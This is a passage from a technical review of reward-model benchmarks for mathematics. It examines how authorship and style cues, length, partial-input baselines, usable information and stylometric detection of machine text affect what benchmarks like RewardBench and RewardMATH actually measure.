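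The OpenAssistant model is a much more extreme case. It scored 95.1% when the correct solution was human and 20.2% when GPT-4o had rewritten it. Against solutions from the pool, it did no better than guessing unless the correct solution was human. It behaves much like the pure source detector in the toy benchmark. Kim and colleagues (2025) suggest that it has a length bias, but length is unlikely to be the whole explanation. They report that a substantial length gap remained after the rewriting. If the rewrites were still shorter than the incorrect solutions, a simple preference for short solutions would have kept the score high.

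The difficulty of the errors also matters, as the last row of the table helps to show. The model in that row, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, is a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution separately. The researchers combined the step scores by taking their geometric mean. Rewriting the correct solutions hardly affected its accuracy, but the model did far better on errors from the pool than on errors by base GPT-4. This suggests that base GPT-4's errors are harder to catch, or that a few of its supposedly incorrect solutions are correct.

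ArmoRM shows the opposite pattern. It scored 98.7% when human solutions were paired with base GPT-4's errors and 73.4% when they were paired with errors from the pool. Across all 14 models, replacing base GPT-4's errors with the pool's lowered the scores of eight of the nine ordinary reward models but raised the scores of four of the five process reward models. If the pool's errors were simply harder, the process reward models should have done worse too.

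More likely, ordinary reward models penalize something in base GPT-4's writing. Kim and colleagues describe its solutions as often less coherent or complete, and most of the models in the pool are chatbots with more polished prose. So in RewardBench's mathematics pairs, reward models may be penalizing base-model text as much as favoring human text.

### Whether rewriting adds a new cue

Having GPT-4o rewrite every correct solution removes the difference between human and model writing, but may introduce one between GPT-4o's writing and that of the model that made the errors. Against base GPT-4, GRM-Gemma-2B scored 66.9% with human solutions and 98.4% with rewrites. Mathematical ability can't explain the gain, since the reward model was the same, and against the pool it scored 42.8%, below chance. Skywork's reward model and a larger GRM model also scored above 98% on rewrites against base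 GPT-4, but only 68.9% against the pool. All three evidently tend to score GPT-4o's text above a base model's, whichever is correct.

Drawing the incorrect solutions from the pool removes that contrast, but in the version with nine rivals per problem, GPT-4o still writes all the correct solutions and only about 5% of the incorrect ones. Each problem therefore has on average 0.45 incorrect solutions by GPT-4o. If no problem has more than one, a reward model that recognised GPT-4o's writing perfectly but knew no mathematics would win the 55% of problems that have none and half of the rest, scoring about 78%. The rebuilt benchmark is therefore exploitable, but none of the 14 real models comes close to exploiting it fully, as the best scored 59.4%.

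The rewrites may also keep traces of the human author's writing. The researchers asked GPT-4o to write its own step-by-step solution based on the one it was given. For the perfect-cube problem, its solution kept two steps almost word for word, including an odd aside that the human writer had put in brackets. A recogniser trained on GPT-4o's ordinary solutions might not identify this one as GPT-4o's.

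Another version draws three correct and three incorrect solutions from the same pool of models and averages the nine pairwise comparisons. The sources still aren't perfectly balanced, because stronger models are right more often. GPT-4o wrote 12.8% of the correct solutions and 5.7% of the incorrect ones, but no single model dominates either side. The Qwen model, which had the lowest score of the three on the original pairs, scored 78.5% on this version, compared with 68.6% for ArmoRM and 56.8% for the OpenAssistant model.

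### Which scores predict useful reward models

If a benchmark measures something useful, reward models with higher scores should help language models give more correct answers. Kim and colleagues (2024) found that this relationship was strong for RewardMATH and weak for RewardBench's mathematics pairs. The 2025 paper helps show which change was responsible for the difference.

It measures how far a reward model falls short when it picks the best of many drafts. With more drafts there is more opportunity to find a correct one, but also more opportunity to find an incorrect one that the reward model overrates. Researchers call the resulting loss overoptimization. The paper defines its degree, γ, as:

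$$\gamma = \frac{\int_0^k |f(x) - g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\,dx}$$

Here x measures how strongly the selection favours high scores. It equals the square root of ln n − (n − 1)/n, where n is the number of drafts, and it grows with n. The upper limit k corresponds to 1,024 drafts. The curve f shows the improvement under an ideal selector, and g shows the improvement under the reward model being tested. A γ of 0 means that the reward model selects as well as the ideal selector. If g stays near zero, so that selection brings almost no improvement, γ is close to 1.

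For drafts by the mathematics model MetaMATH-Mistral-7B, with improvement measured by correctness, the OpenAssistant model had a γ of 0.99. It was nearly useless for choosing between drafts, even though it scored 95.1% on RewardBench's mathematics pairs. ArmoRM had a γ of 0.78, InternLM2-7B 0.60 and the Qwen model 0.46.

The next table shows how well each version of the benchmark predicted γ across the 14 reward models. The numbers are r², the share of the variation in γ that a straight-line fit to the benchmark score accounts for.

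| Correct solution | One error by base GPT-4 | One error from the pool | Nine errors from the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.03 | 0.25 | not tested |
| GPT-4o rewrite | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.94 |

Changing the author on only one side improves prediction slightly. Changing the author on both sides raises r² from 0.03 to 0.82, and increasing the number of rivals from one to nine raises it to 0.94. The change of authors therefore explains most of the improvement in prediction, although the extra rivals explain most of InternLM2-7B's lower score. Drafts from a second language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, showed the same pattern with somewhat lower values.

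This is good evidence that the original pairs are a poor guide to choosing between drafts, but it doesn't prove that source cues are the only reason. In one version, GPT-4o wrote both the correct and the incorrect solutions, in three styles each, and r² was 0.41. Replacing the incorrect solutions with ones from the pool raised r² to 0.68, even though the correct and incorrect solutions then came from less similar sources. A variety of errors evidently helps too, perhaps because reward models are used on solutions with many kinds of mistakes.

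The evidence on reinforcement learning is weaker. The team used ten of the reward models to train MetaMATH-Mistral-7B with proximal policy optimization, a standard algorithm. The resulting language models solved between 26.0% and 30.2% of the MATH500 problems. With 500 problems, each percentage has a standard error of about two points, so much of the ranking could be noise. The versions that best predicted γ also weren't the best at predicting these results.

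The code pairs show that removing source cues isn't enough to make a benchmark predictive. Kim and colleagues (2025) built a code test from three correct and three incorrect programs per problem, written by five language models. Across nine reward models, this test predicted best-of-16 results on a separate programming test better than RewardBench's code pairs did. Pairs that differ by a token or two are good for testing whether a reward model detects a bug, but a language model's drafts usually differ in many more ways.

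### How later papers use the benchmark

*Confidence as a Reward* (2025) used eight open language models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families as reward models, without further training. Their scores on RewardMATH correlated at 0.83 with their accuracy at solving problems from the wider MATH test set. This supports the view that mathematical ability matters on RewardMATH, although the sample is small and more capable models tend to do better on most tests.

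Researchers don't always score the benchmark in the same way. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) kept the 483 problems but picked one of the nine incorrect solutions at random for each, which raises the expected score from guessing from 10% to 50%. It found that judges with access to external tools beat ordinary judges by a wider margin on these pairs than on RewardBench's mathematics pairs. A score of 60% would be only a little better than guessing on these pairs, but with all nine incorrect solutions included, it would beat all 14 reward models in the 2025 experiments.

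## What can be predicted without the question

A partial-input baseline is a predictor that guesses the label of each test item from only part of it, such as the answers without the question. If it does much better than chance, a reward model could also score well without the missing part. This test uses the answers a benchmark already has, whereas Kim and colleagues had to collect new solutions to find out how much of a high mathematics score came from who wrote the solutions.

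### Inference without a premise

The idea comes from natural language inference. To build SNLI and MultiNLI, the task's two largest datasets at the time, researchers showed crowd workers a premise and asked them to write one hypothesis for each label: implied, contradicted or neutral. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It got 67.0% of SNLI's test items right, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI's two test sets, it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for the same baseline.

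The crowd workers had found quick ways to write hypotheses. To contradict a premise, they often wrote "nobody" or "never", or said that somebody was asleep. For an implied hypothesis, they replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". For a neutral one, they tended to add a reason or purpose, which made it longer, and half of all hypotheses with at least 12 tokens were neutral. Because each label is right, the pattern is visible only across the whole dataset.

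Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran the same kind of test on ten datasets in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*. On six of them, their classifier was more accurate than always guessing the most common label. It scored 69.0% on SNLI and 86.6% on SPR, where the best published result for a model that received both sentences was 80.6%. On the other four datasets, it did no better than guessing the most common label. Those four are also the smallest, with between 3,400 and 10,000 examples, so the classifier may have had too little data to find a cue. Some preference benchmarks, including the core of RewardBench, are even smaller.

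In one story-completion test, each short story has a right and a wrong ending, both written by the same person so that differences between authors couldn't give the answer away. *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style* (2017) reports that a linear classifier using style features still reached 72.4% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. People evidently write differently when they have to produce a wrong ending. Pairs of answers from a single author may therefore still contain cues to the label, especially if somebody asked for the wrong answer on purpose.

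### What a failed baseline leaves open

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, built a version of SNLI with a shortcut that no partial-input baseline could detect. They added one code word to the premise and another to the hypothesis. Each combination of code words appeared with only one label, but each word alone appeared equally often with all three. A model given both sentences could therefore score 100% by looking up the combination, while a model given only one sentence would learn nothing about the label from its code word.

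The real SNLI has a weaker cue of this kind. Feng and colleagues' hypothesis-only model scored 70.1%. Adding the last noun of the premise to its input raised the score to 74.6%, which eliminated about 15% of its errors. In one example, the noun "camera" was enough for the model to correctly label "The young boy is crying" as a contradiction. This was probably an association learned from training data in which children smile at cameras, rather than an inference from the premise.

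Preference pairs could have a similar cue. For example, correct answers might tend to repeat the question's wording, while incorrect ones paraphrase it. A baseline that receives only the answers can't detect the repetition and might do no better than chance. A reward model also receives the question, so it could pick the right answers by counting shared words, without checking whether the answers are correct.

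### What a successful baseline leaves open

A baseline can also succeed on a benchmark by using a cue that the full model does not use. Gururangan and colleagues took their baseline's success as a sign that inference models relied heavily on cues in the hypothesis. They divided SNLI's test items into "easy" ones, which the baseline had classified correctly, and "hard" ones, which it had not. The best inference model they tested scored 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. The drop is large, but a model that used only the baseline's cues would have scored close to zero on the hard items. Some of those items are probably also harder for other reasons.

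Whether a model uses a cue depends partly on the model. On Srikanth and Rudinger's rewritten premises, where the hypothesis still points to the old label, the full model was usually right, but a simple word-counting model that also received both sentences got only 16% right. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) compared two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on ten surface features that vary with the label in MultiNLI. They edited each feature out of the text while trying to keep the right label the same. BERT's predictions depended on nine of the features and RoBERTa's on six, and one of the strongest cues in the data affected neither model.

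In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) studied benchmarks in which a judge reads the log of an AI agent's failed run and names the step where it went wrong. In one set of 311 runs, the benchmark's builders had inserted an error at one step. The agent recorded its reasoning up to that step but not afterwards, so a rule that picked the last step with any reasoning was right 99.7% of the time, compared with 58.8% for GPT-4.1.

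Xu and Gao then filled in reasoning for the later steps, which moved the cue but not the error. GPT-4.1's score fell by 4 points and Claude Sonnet 5's by 9. Judges that Xu and Gao had fine-tuned on the benchmark's own labels fell by between 31 and 99 points, from scores of at least 99.7%. Reward models seldom train on a benchmark's own pairs, so they are more like GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 than the fine-tuned judges.

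Two predictors can use different cues even when their scores are equal. On a second benchmark, a classifier that read one step at a time and GPT-4.1 each located 82 of 163 errors. Only 36 of these were the same errors, slightly fewer than the 41 expected if their successes were unrelated. For this reason, Xu and Gao recommend reporting a judge's accuracy on the items that the baseline gets wrong. GPT-4.1 located 57% of the errors that the classifier missed, compared with 50% of all errors.

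In a reward model benchmark, the pairs that a source-based baseline gets wrong are opposed pairs, which may be harder or have more labelling errors. A benchmark may also have no such pairs. A baseline that always picks the human solution is right on every mathematics pair in RewardBench, which leaves none for testing the reward model.

### A series of baselines for preference pairs

A baseline for preference pairs can use the same formula as a reward model. Let φ(y) be a list of measurements of answer y, such as its length and its number of headings, and let w be a weight for each. The predicted probability that answer A is the chosen one is then:

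$$P(A \text{ chosen}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w \cdot (\varphi(A) - \varphi(B))}}$$

Researchers fit the weights on some of the pairs and test them on the rest, keeping all pairs with the same question in the same group. The question alone can't help, because both answers in a pair share it.

The table sets out six baselines, roughly from the least information to the most, with what each would establish by beating chance.

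| Baseline | What it receives | What success would establish |
|---|---|---|
| Length | The number of words in each answer | Length varies with the label |
| Formatting and function words | Headings, lists, and counts of words such as "the" and "so" | Style varies with the label in more ways than length |
| Source label | The name of each answer's author | Some authors' answers win more often |
| Masked answer | The text with numbers and symbols blanked out | Some pairs can be ranked without checking the calculation |
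| Whole answer | The text as written | Some pairs can be ranked without the question |
| Question and answer | Everything a reward model receives | The label is predictable, by fair means or not |

The first two baselines can't check a calculation, so a high score from either is strong evidence of a stylistic cue. That cue may not identify the author, however. For instance, if a language model writes longer solutions when it makes errors, a length baseline would score well even on pairs that all came from that model.

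A reward model doesn't see the source label, so a perfect score from the label alone shows only that a model could exploit the benchmark if the text revealed the author. That score is 100% by construction on the 447 mathematics pairs and 50% on pairs whose two responses share an author.

Masking is the most informative step for mathematics. In the perfect-cube pair, masking the numbers and symbols would leave little of the human solution but eight steps of first-person explanation in GPT-4's. If a masked-answer baseline scored close to 100% on such pairs, it would show that a model can do well without checking the arithmetic. A score slightly above chance would be harder to interpret, because the remaining words can also contain mistakes, such as saying to add two quantities that should be multiplied. Masking would also hide one sign of authorship in the perfect-cube pair, the choice between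 a dot and a cross for multiplication.

The gap between the masked and the whole answer therefore mixes evidence about correctness with whatever style the symbols carry. The whole-answer baseline is even more ambiguous, because a capable model can find many mistakes without reading the question.

A baseline trained on the benchmark's own pairs can find cues that no reward model has had the chance to learn. Training it instead on a particular reward model's preference data, then testing it on the benchmark, would show which cues carry over.

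### Baselines on preference data

No one seems to have published the accuracy of a length-only or answer-only baseline on RewardBench, RewardBench 2 or RM-Bench. Existing results either cover other datasets or don't include an accuracy figure.

A length-only score is easy to derive when a paper divides its test pairs by length. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) uses preference data in which the chosen answer is the longer one in 58% of pairs. Always picking the longer answer would be right on all of those pairs and wrong on all pairs where the chosen answer is shorter, for an overall score of 58%. When the researchers trained a reward model to correct for length, its accuracy fell where the chosen answer was longer and rose where it was shorter, as one would expect if the uncorrected model had been rewarding length.

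In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the correct, human-written solution is usually the shorter one. Always picking the shorter solution would therefore probably score well above 50%, but the published average lengths don't show how far above.

Ravuru and Srivastava looked for surface cues in RewardBench 2. They used a language model to generate candidate features that a short program can test for, such as whether an answer has more than a certain number of list items. They kept the features that varied with the label in each half of the data. They report odds ratios, where a ratio of 2 means that the odds of a particular label are twice as high when the feature is present as when it is absent.

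In the Focus subset, nine of the ten strongest features were properties such as length and formatting rather than particular words. In Factuality, headings correlated with the label, as did an instructional opening phrase in Math. In Safety, apologetic refusals had an odds ratio of 161. In the subset that tests precise instructions, none of 95 candidate features passed.

These results suggest that much of RewardBench 2 has surface cues, but they don't show how many pairs the cues would decide. A feature that appears in 5% of answers can have a very large odds ratio and still decide few pairs. Some cues are also legitimate. If a prompt asks for something dangerous, refusing may be what makes an answer correct.

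The clearest test of a source label comes from EmoPrefer, a benchmark of human preferences. People watched a video clip and picked the more accurate of two descriptions of the emotions in it, each written by a different AI model. In *Style over Substance*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) fitted a logistic regression to the lengths of the two descriptions and the names of the models that wrote them. The regression used neither the video nor the text of the descriptions, but reached a weighted F1 score (close to accuracy on this task) of 65.8. It scored 65.5 with the names alone and 56.1 with the lengths alone. Judges with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the same data, scored 66.5 from the text and 66.8 with video and sound.

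As with the agent logs, similar scores don't prove that the judges relied on authorship, so Yang and colleagues also looked at the 552 of 1,625 pairs in which the person preferred the description by the model that usually loses. The fine-tuned judges picked the usual winner in 63% to 80% of them. This is good evidence that they followed the source, which a simple classifier could identify from the text with 99.5% accuracy. But the percentages probably overstate the effect, because only one person labelled each pair. Where that person made a mistake, a judge that picked the better description would count as following the source.

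### Removing the question from a reward model's input

Researchers can delete the question from an existing reward model's input instead of training a new predictor. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* with four mathematics reward models that had been trained to estimate the probability that a solution is correct, not to rank pairs.

A language model wrote 32 solutions to each question. Xu and colleagues scored every solution, then altered the input and measured how much the score changed. In some tests they deleted the question, replaced it with the question from another problem, or replaced its numbers with random ones. In others they deleted the first half of the solution, the second half, or everything except the final answer.

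Deleting the question changed the scores less than substituting another problem's question, and altering the numbers changed them more than either, especially on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Of all the deletions, leaving only the final answer had the largest effect. A reward model's ranking of the solutions also changed less when the question was removed than when half of the working was removed.

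The team then tested best-of-N selection. The table gives the average percentage of problems solved on four mathematics tests. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct wrote the drafts in the first two groups and averaged 64.4% without selection. A much weaker Llama model with 1 billion parameters wrote the drafts in the last two groups and averaged 24.8% without selection.

| Reward model | N | Own question | No question | Another problem's question |
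|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B | 4 | 66.2% | 65.3% | 65.0% |
| Skywork 1.5B | 8 | 66.2% | 66.0% | 65.2% |
| Skywork 1.5B | 16 | 66.5% | 66.1% | 65.4% |
| Skywork 7B | 4 | 65.8% | 65.5% | 63.5% |
| Skywork 7B | 8 | 66.7% | 65.8% | 64.4% |
| Skywork 7B | 16 | 67.4% | 67.2% | 64.7% |
| Llama 8B, scores whole solutions | 4 | 31.8% | 29.8% | 25.4% |
| Llama 8B, scores whole solutions | 8 | 35.2% | 32.2% | 24.0% |
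| Llama 8B, scores each step | 4 | 29.5% | 29.1% | 23.1% |
| Llama 8B, scores each step | 8 | 33.0% | 31.1% | 23.2% |

With the smaller Skywork model, deleting the question reduced performance by 0.2 to 0.9 points. Selection had improved performance by only about two points, which left little room for a drop. The differences are also small enough to be partly noise. On the MATH500 problems, this reward model did slightly better without the question at all three values of N.

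The weaker drafts make a better test because selection raised their average by 5 to 10 points. Deleting the question reduced that gain by 0.4 to 3.0 points, so 71% to 91% of it remained. So these reward models do use the question, but most of their ability to pick a good draft doesn't depend on it.

Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly assess whether a solution is coherent, and that the role of understanding the problem "is overstated". But a competent checker would also produce roughly these results, because a mathematics solution often restates its problem. If it begins "The train leaves at 14:40 and arrives at 17:05", a reader can check the subtraction without having the question. In the perfect-cube pair, a reader who has never seen the problem can notice that 60 isn't 2 × 15. A good checker should lower the score when given the wrong question rather than none, because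 the solution then contradicts the question.

The surviving gain also can't come from recognising authors, because one language model wrote all the drafts for a problem. The reward models must have responded to something that differs between that model's right and wrong drafts, such as a visible slip or a hesitant style. The wrong-question results are also evidence against the reward models detecting only style. A pure style detector would rank the drafts the same way whatever the question, but the gain on the weaker drafts almost disappeared with another problem's question.

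To test for source detection, researchers would have to delete the question from pairs whose two answers have different authors. If ArmoRM still scored close to 98.7% on RewardBench's mathematics pairs, it could be checking each solution for internal errors or detecting traces of authorship. Masking the numbers as well would prevent most of the checking. LLMBar's adversarial pairs would be a useful comparison because an answer to a slightly different instruction may contain no mistake when read without the prompt. A reward model that still picked the chosen answer would have to be using some cue other than mistakes.

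Reward models are rarely trained on empty prompts, so their scores may shift for that reason alone when the prompt is removed. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) avoids this by replacing the prompt with one fixed, generic instruction, and also tests wrong prompts and paraphrases. It uses these tests to study how scores vary between prompts, but the same replacement would work for measuring reward accuracy.

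### Usable information

Accuracy counts how many pairs a cue gets right. Researchers who want to know whether the rest of the text adds anything beyond the cue can use a measure called usable information, or V-information. It is the amount by which an input reduces a predictor's uncertainty about the label, in bits. The V stands for a family of models, such as all versions of a particular language model that fine-tuning could produce:

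$$I_V(X \to Y) = H_V(Y) - H_V(Y \mid X)$$

$$H_V(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in V} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[X](Y)\right]$$

Here f[X](Y) is the probability that model f gives to the true label Y after receiving input X. The second line is the average penalty for uncertainty over the data, for the best model in the family. H_V(Y) is the same quantity for a model that receives an empty input. The result depends on the family because information that one model can use may be useless to another. For example, an encrypted answer key contains every label, but a small language model can't decrypt it.

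Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024), in *Data Checklist*, turn this measure into a set of tests for datasets. Their sufficiency test asks whether a feature, written Φ(X), already contains all the usable information in the input. It passes if the full input adds less than a small threshold, which they set at 0.01 bits:

$$I_V(X \to Y \mid \Phi(X)) = H_V(Y \mid \Phi(X)) - H_V(Y \mid \Phi(X), X) < 0.01$$

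Suppose the longer answer is chosen in 80% of pairs, and a predictor given only the lengths always assigns it a probability of 80%. A second predictor, also given the full text, is right 95% of the time, always with 95% confidence.

| Input | Right | Remaining uncertainty | Usable information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 1.000 bits | 0 |
| Lengths | 80% | 0.722 bits | 0.278 bits |
| Lengths and text | 95% | 0.286 bits | 0.714 bits |

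The text adds 0.436 bits to what the lengths provide, so length isn't sufficient and the test fails. If the second predictor had also been right only 80% of the time with 80% confidence, the text would have added nothing and the test would have passed. The benchmark would then measure nothing beyond length, at least for that family of models.

Zhang and colleagues applied their tests to preference datasets that developers use to train models. SHP consists of pairs of Reddit comments, labelled by which got more upvotes. HH-helpful consists of pairs of chatbot replies that crowd workers compared for helpfulness. Using the language model T5, they found that the difference in length provided 0.066 bits of usable information on SHP and 0.037 bits on HH-helpful. The text added another 0.069 and 0.079 bits, so length alone was not sufficient in either dataset. It accounted for about half of the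 usable information in SHP and a third in HH-helpful.

Repeating the shorter SHP comment until it was as long as the other one reduced the usable information from 0.117 bits for the ordinary text to 0.031 bits. Repetition also makes a comment look odd, which may have hidden other cues, so the drop probably exaggerates the role of length.

The team tested other features on a third dataset, UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 had scored the answers. Once a model had the gap between the two answers' scores, the text added only 0.0026 bits, as expected, because the preference labels came from those scores. Non-English text provided almost no usable information.

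Cues in training data can change how a model behaves. Zhang and colleagues removed the SHP pairs in which one comment was more than twice as long as the other, leaving 110,000 of 199,000. They then trained a language model on the remaining pairs with direct preference optimization, which needs no separate reward model. Its accuracy on test pairs fell by only 0.11 points, but its average reply shrank from 109 words to 57. A reward model trained on the unfiltered pairs could likewise favor longer replies on any benchmark.

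Usable information is a property of a dataset, not of a reward model, and it can't separate two features that always go together. In RewardBench's mathematics subset, an author label would provide the full bit of information about which solution is correct, so the text could add nothing. The author label would pass the sufficiency test, and so would a label for whether the final answer was right.

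## How well authorship can be read from an answer

An answer's source can affect a reward model's score only if the text reveals that source. Researchers measure how much the text reveals about its source using stylometry, which identifies authors by measurable writing habits.

### How stylometry works

Researchers take texts by known authors and turn each into a list of numbers. A traditional choice is to count function words such as "the", "of" and "so", because everyone needs them whatever the topic and few people choose them deliberately. Other measurements cover punctuation, sentence length, vocabulary and formatting. For programs, *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (Bisztray, Gruschka and colleagues, 2025) lists equivalents such as indentation, brace placement, variable naming and comment density. Researchers then train a classifier to find the combination of measurements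 that best separates the authors, and test it on texts held out of training.

Suppose a problem asks for the area of a rectangle that is twice as long as it is wide and has a perimeter of 36. A person writes, "Let the width be w. Then 6w = 36, so w = 6 and the area is 6 · 12 = 72." A language model gets the last multiplication wrong and writes, "First, we need to find the width. Let the width be w, so the length is 2w. The perimeter is then 6w = 36, which gives us w = 6. Therefore, the area is 6 × 12 = 74."

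| Feature | Human solution | Model solution |
|---|---|---|
| Words, not counting symbols | 10 | 26 |
| Words per sentence | 5 | 6.5 |
| Uses of "we" or "us" | 0 | 2 |
| Crosses for multiplication | 0 | 1 |

Imagine that training on many such solutions has produced this formula for the log-odds that a language model wrote the text:

$$L = -3 + 0.2 \times (\text{words per sentence}) + 1 \times (\text{"we" or "us"}) + 2 \times (\text{crosses})$$

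The classifier gives the human solution a score of −2, a 12% probability of machine authorship, and the model's solution a score of 2.3, or 91%. It separates the right answer from the wrong one without checking the arithmetic. Correcting the model's 74 to 72 would change none of the features, so the probability would stay at 91%.

The example also shows why authorship is harder to judge in short texts, where a single symbol matters more than it would in a long essay. If the person had typed a cross instead of a dot, the log-odds would be 0 and the probability 50%.

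### Telling language models apart

Many recent classifiers are language models fine-tuned on raw text, which learn their own cues instead of relying on a hand-built list of features. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) built one to tell apart answers from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, using 10,000 answers per model for training and 1,000 for testing. All five models answered the same prompts, so the classifier couldn't identify a model by the topic of its answers.

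The classifier identified the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. With only two models to choose between, its accuracy ranged from 97.2% to 99.9%. A much simpler classifier, a logistic regression on the frequencies of words and two-word phrases, still reached 85.5%. Its strongest cues were words and phrases such as "certainly" and "overall" for GPT-4o, and "according to" and "based on" for Claude.

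Closely related models are harder to tell apart. Among four sizes of Qwen2.5, the classifier identified the right one 59.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When the answers came from one model under different sampling settings, it was right at most 59.6% of the time when choosing between two. Pairs of answers from a single model, like those that Frick and colleagues used, therefore contain few cues about their source.

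However, the classifier distinguished a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's chat version from its base version 96.8% of the time. This difference between chat and base models may explain why three reward models in Kim and colleagues' experiments scored GPT-4o's rewrites above base GPT-4's solutions in about 98% of pairs.

Recent language models can identify a text's source to some extent without special training. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single story, news article or op-ed and asked which model had written it. The texts came from 34 models built by 11 companies. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right company for 99.8% of texts by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models, but for only 35.1% of the others. It named the exact model 10.7% of the time. Its explanations and those of other models cite small habits, such as GPT models using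 curly quotation marks and leaving out the comma before "and" in a list, and Claude putting spaces around its dashes.

Many of the errors followed a pattern. Fable 5.2 and two other models each attributed at least 89% of texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 to Claude. Desai and colleagues consider this consistent with reports that Moonshot trained its models on Claude's output. Sun and colleagues deliberately produced a similar effect by training two different base models on the same ChatGPT dialogues, which reduced the accuracy of telling the two apart from 96.5% to 59.8%. A reward model that favours GPT-like text may therefore also favour the output of several other companies' models.

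### What survives rewriting

Sun and colleagues also altered the answers to locate the cues to authorship. The table gives the results for the five chatbots and for four base models, which had continued passages of web text.

| Text given to the classifier | Five chatbots | Four base models |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.1% | 87.3% |
| Punctuation and formatting removed | 95.1% | 75.4% |
| The same, with the words shuffled | 88.9% | 68.3% |
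| The same, with the letters shuffled | 39.1% | 38.9% |
| Formatting only | 73.1% | 38.5% |
| Paraphrased by another language model | 91.4% | 71.7% |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8% | 74.0% |
| Summarized in one paragraph | 58.1% | 44.7% |
| Guessing | 20% | 25% |

Formatting alone is a good cue to which chatbot wrote an answer, but removing it hardly matters because the wording is a better cue. The high scores after paraphrase and translation into Chinese suggest that the models also differ in the content of their answers, since almost none of the original wording would survive translation. A benchmark therefore can't eliminate source cues just by removing headings and bullet points.

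Sun and colleagues trained a new classifier on each kind of altered text, so their figures show what information remains, not whether an existing classifier would still detect it. Existing detectors often do worse than these retrained classifiers. Bisztray and colleagues cite CodeMirage, a benchmark of human and machine code in ten programming languages. On this benchmark, the F1 score, which combines missed detections and false alarms, fell from 0.95 to 0.65 after another language model paraphrased the programs.

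Whether a rewritten answer still looks human also depends on how it was rewritten. In *SnapJudge*, Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026) had language models rework human-written mathematical proofs in several ways, then ran a machine-text detector on them. The detector flagged only 7.6% of the proofs when a model rewrote the whole passage, but 89.1% when a model wrote a new proof from an outline of the logical steps. GPT-4o's rewrites of RewardBench's human solutions probably fall between the two, so some may still look human and others may look like GPT-4o's own writing.

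### Human and machine text, from essays to proofs

The best detectors make few mistakes on ordinary prose. Desai and colleagues collected 36,427 documents averaging about 750 words, including student essays, news, fiction and peer reviews. Gemini 4 Carbon, which received only a written instruction, caught 97% of the fully machine-written documents and wrongly flagged one of the 9,687 human ones. Pangram 4.1, a commercial product trained to detect machine-written text, also caught 97% and flagged no human documents.

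Since developers build reward models from language models, a reward model may start with some of this ability. But the ability is recent. On a smaller sample, GPT-4o scored 55%, against 50% for guessing, and scores closely tracked the models' general capabilities. Most of the reward models in the RewardBench and RewardMATH experiments are small and date from 2024, so they probably couldn't name an author if asked. They could still have learned to reward particular writing habits, just as much older and smaller models such as BERT learned to separate the five chatbots with 91.1% accuracy after training on labelled examples.

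Mathematics gives an author fewer choices of wording, and notation is largely conventional. To test whether detectors can still tell a model's writing from a human's, Huang and colleagues took proofs and ordinary paragraphs from research papers that predate ChatGPT. They gave a language model the whole paper with one passage missing and asked it to write that passage in the paper's style. The next table gives the share of passages by five strong models that each detector identified from the LaTeX source, the typesetting code used for most mathematical papers. Except where noted, each detector's threshold allows it to flag 0.1% of human passages.

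| Detector | Paragraphs caught | Proofs caught |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-built style features | 1.4% | 0.0% |
| Word frequencies | 35.9% | 30.8% |
| Pangram 4, with its own threshold | 79.7% | 36.3% |
| Pangram 4, with the threshold reset | 90.8% | 87.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, fine-tuned on such passages | 95.7% | 93.8% |

Pangram 4 detects more than 99% of machine text in its own tests, which exclude mathematical prompts, but only 36.3% of machine-written proofs, so accuracy on essays can carry over badly to mathematics. Resetting the threshold using human mathematical writing recovers most of the loss, because Pangram's scores already separated human and machine proofs quite well but the original threshold had been chosen for prose.

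Preference benchmarks rank two answers, which doesn't require a threshold, so the relevant measure is the chance that a random machine passage gets a higher machine-authorship score than a random human one. For SnapJudge, a version of the detector that reads an image of the page, this chance was 99% on proofs, although it caught only 91.8% of machine-written proofs at the strict threshold.

A detector can be useless for accusing somebody of cheating and still rank most pairs of proofs correctly by source. If the scores of human and machine proofs followed bell curves of equal width, the word-frequency classifier, which caught 30.8% of proofs, would rank about 97% of random pairs correctly. That assumption is somewhat optimistic, since it predicts 99.9% for SnapJudge instead of the measured 99%.

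The detectors also don't seem to work by finding mistakes. Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol judge whether each proof was correct. The detectors flagged nearly as many of the correct machine proofs as of the incorrect ones, and none of the incorrect human proofs. So the traces of authorship in these proofs are largely separate from correctness, and a reward model would need such traces to rank by source alone.

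Authorship should in one respect be easier to identify in RewardBench's mathematics pairs, since nobody asked base GPT-4 to imitate the human solutions. But the human solutions are short, averaging 219 tokens, and Sun and colleagues found that their classifiers' accuracy kept rising up to about 256 tokens. Length needn't be a serious obstacle, though, since the fine-tuned detectors still caught more than 80% on proofs of fewer than 100 words.

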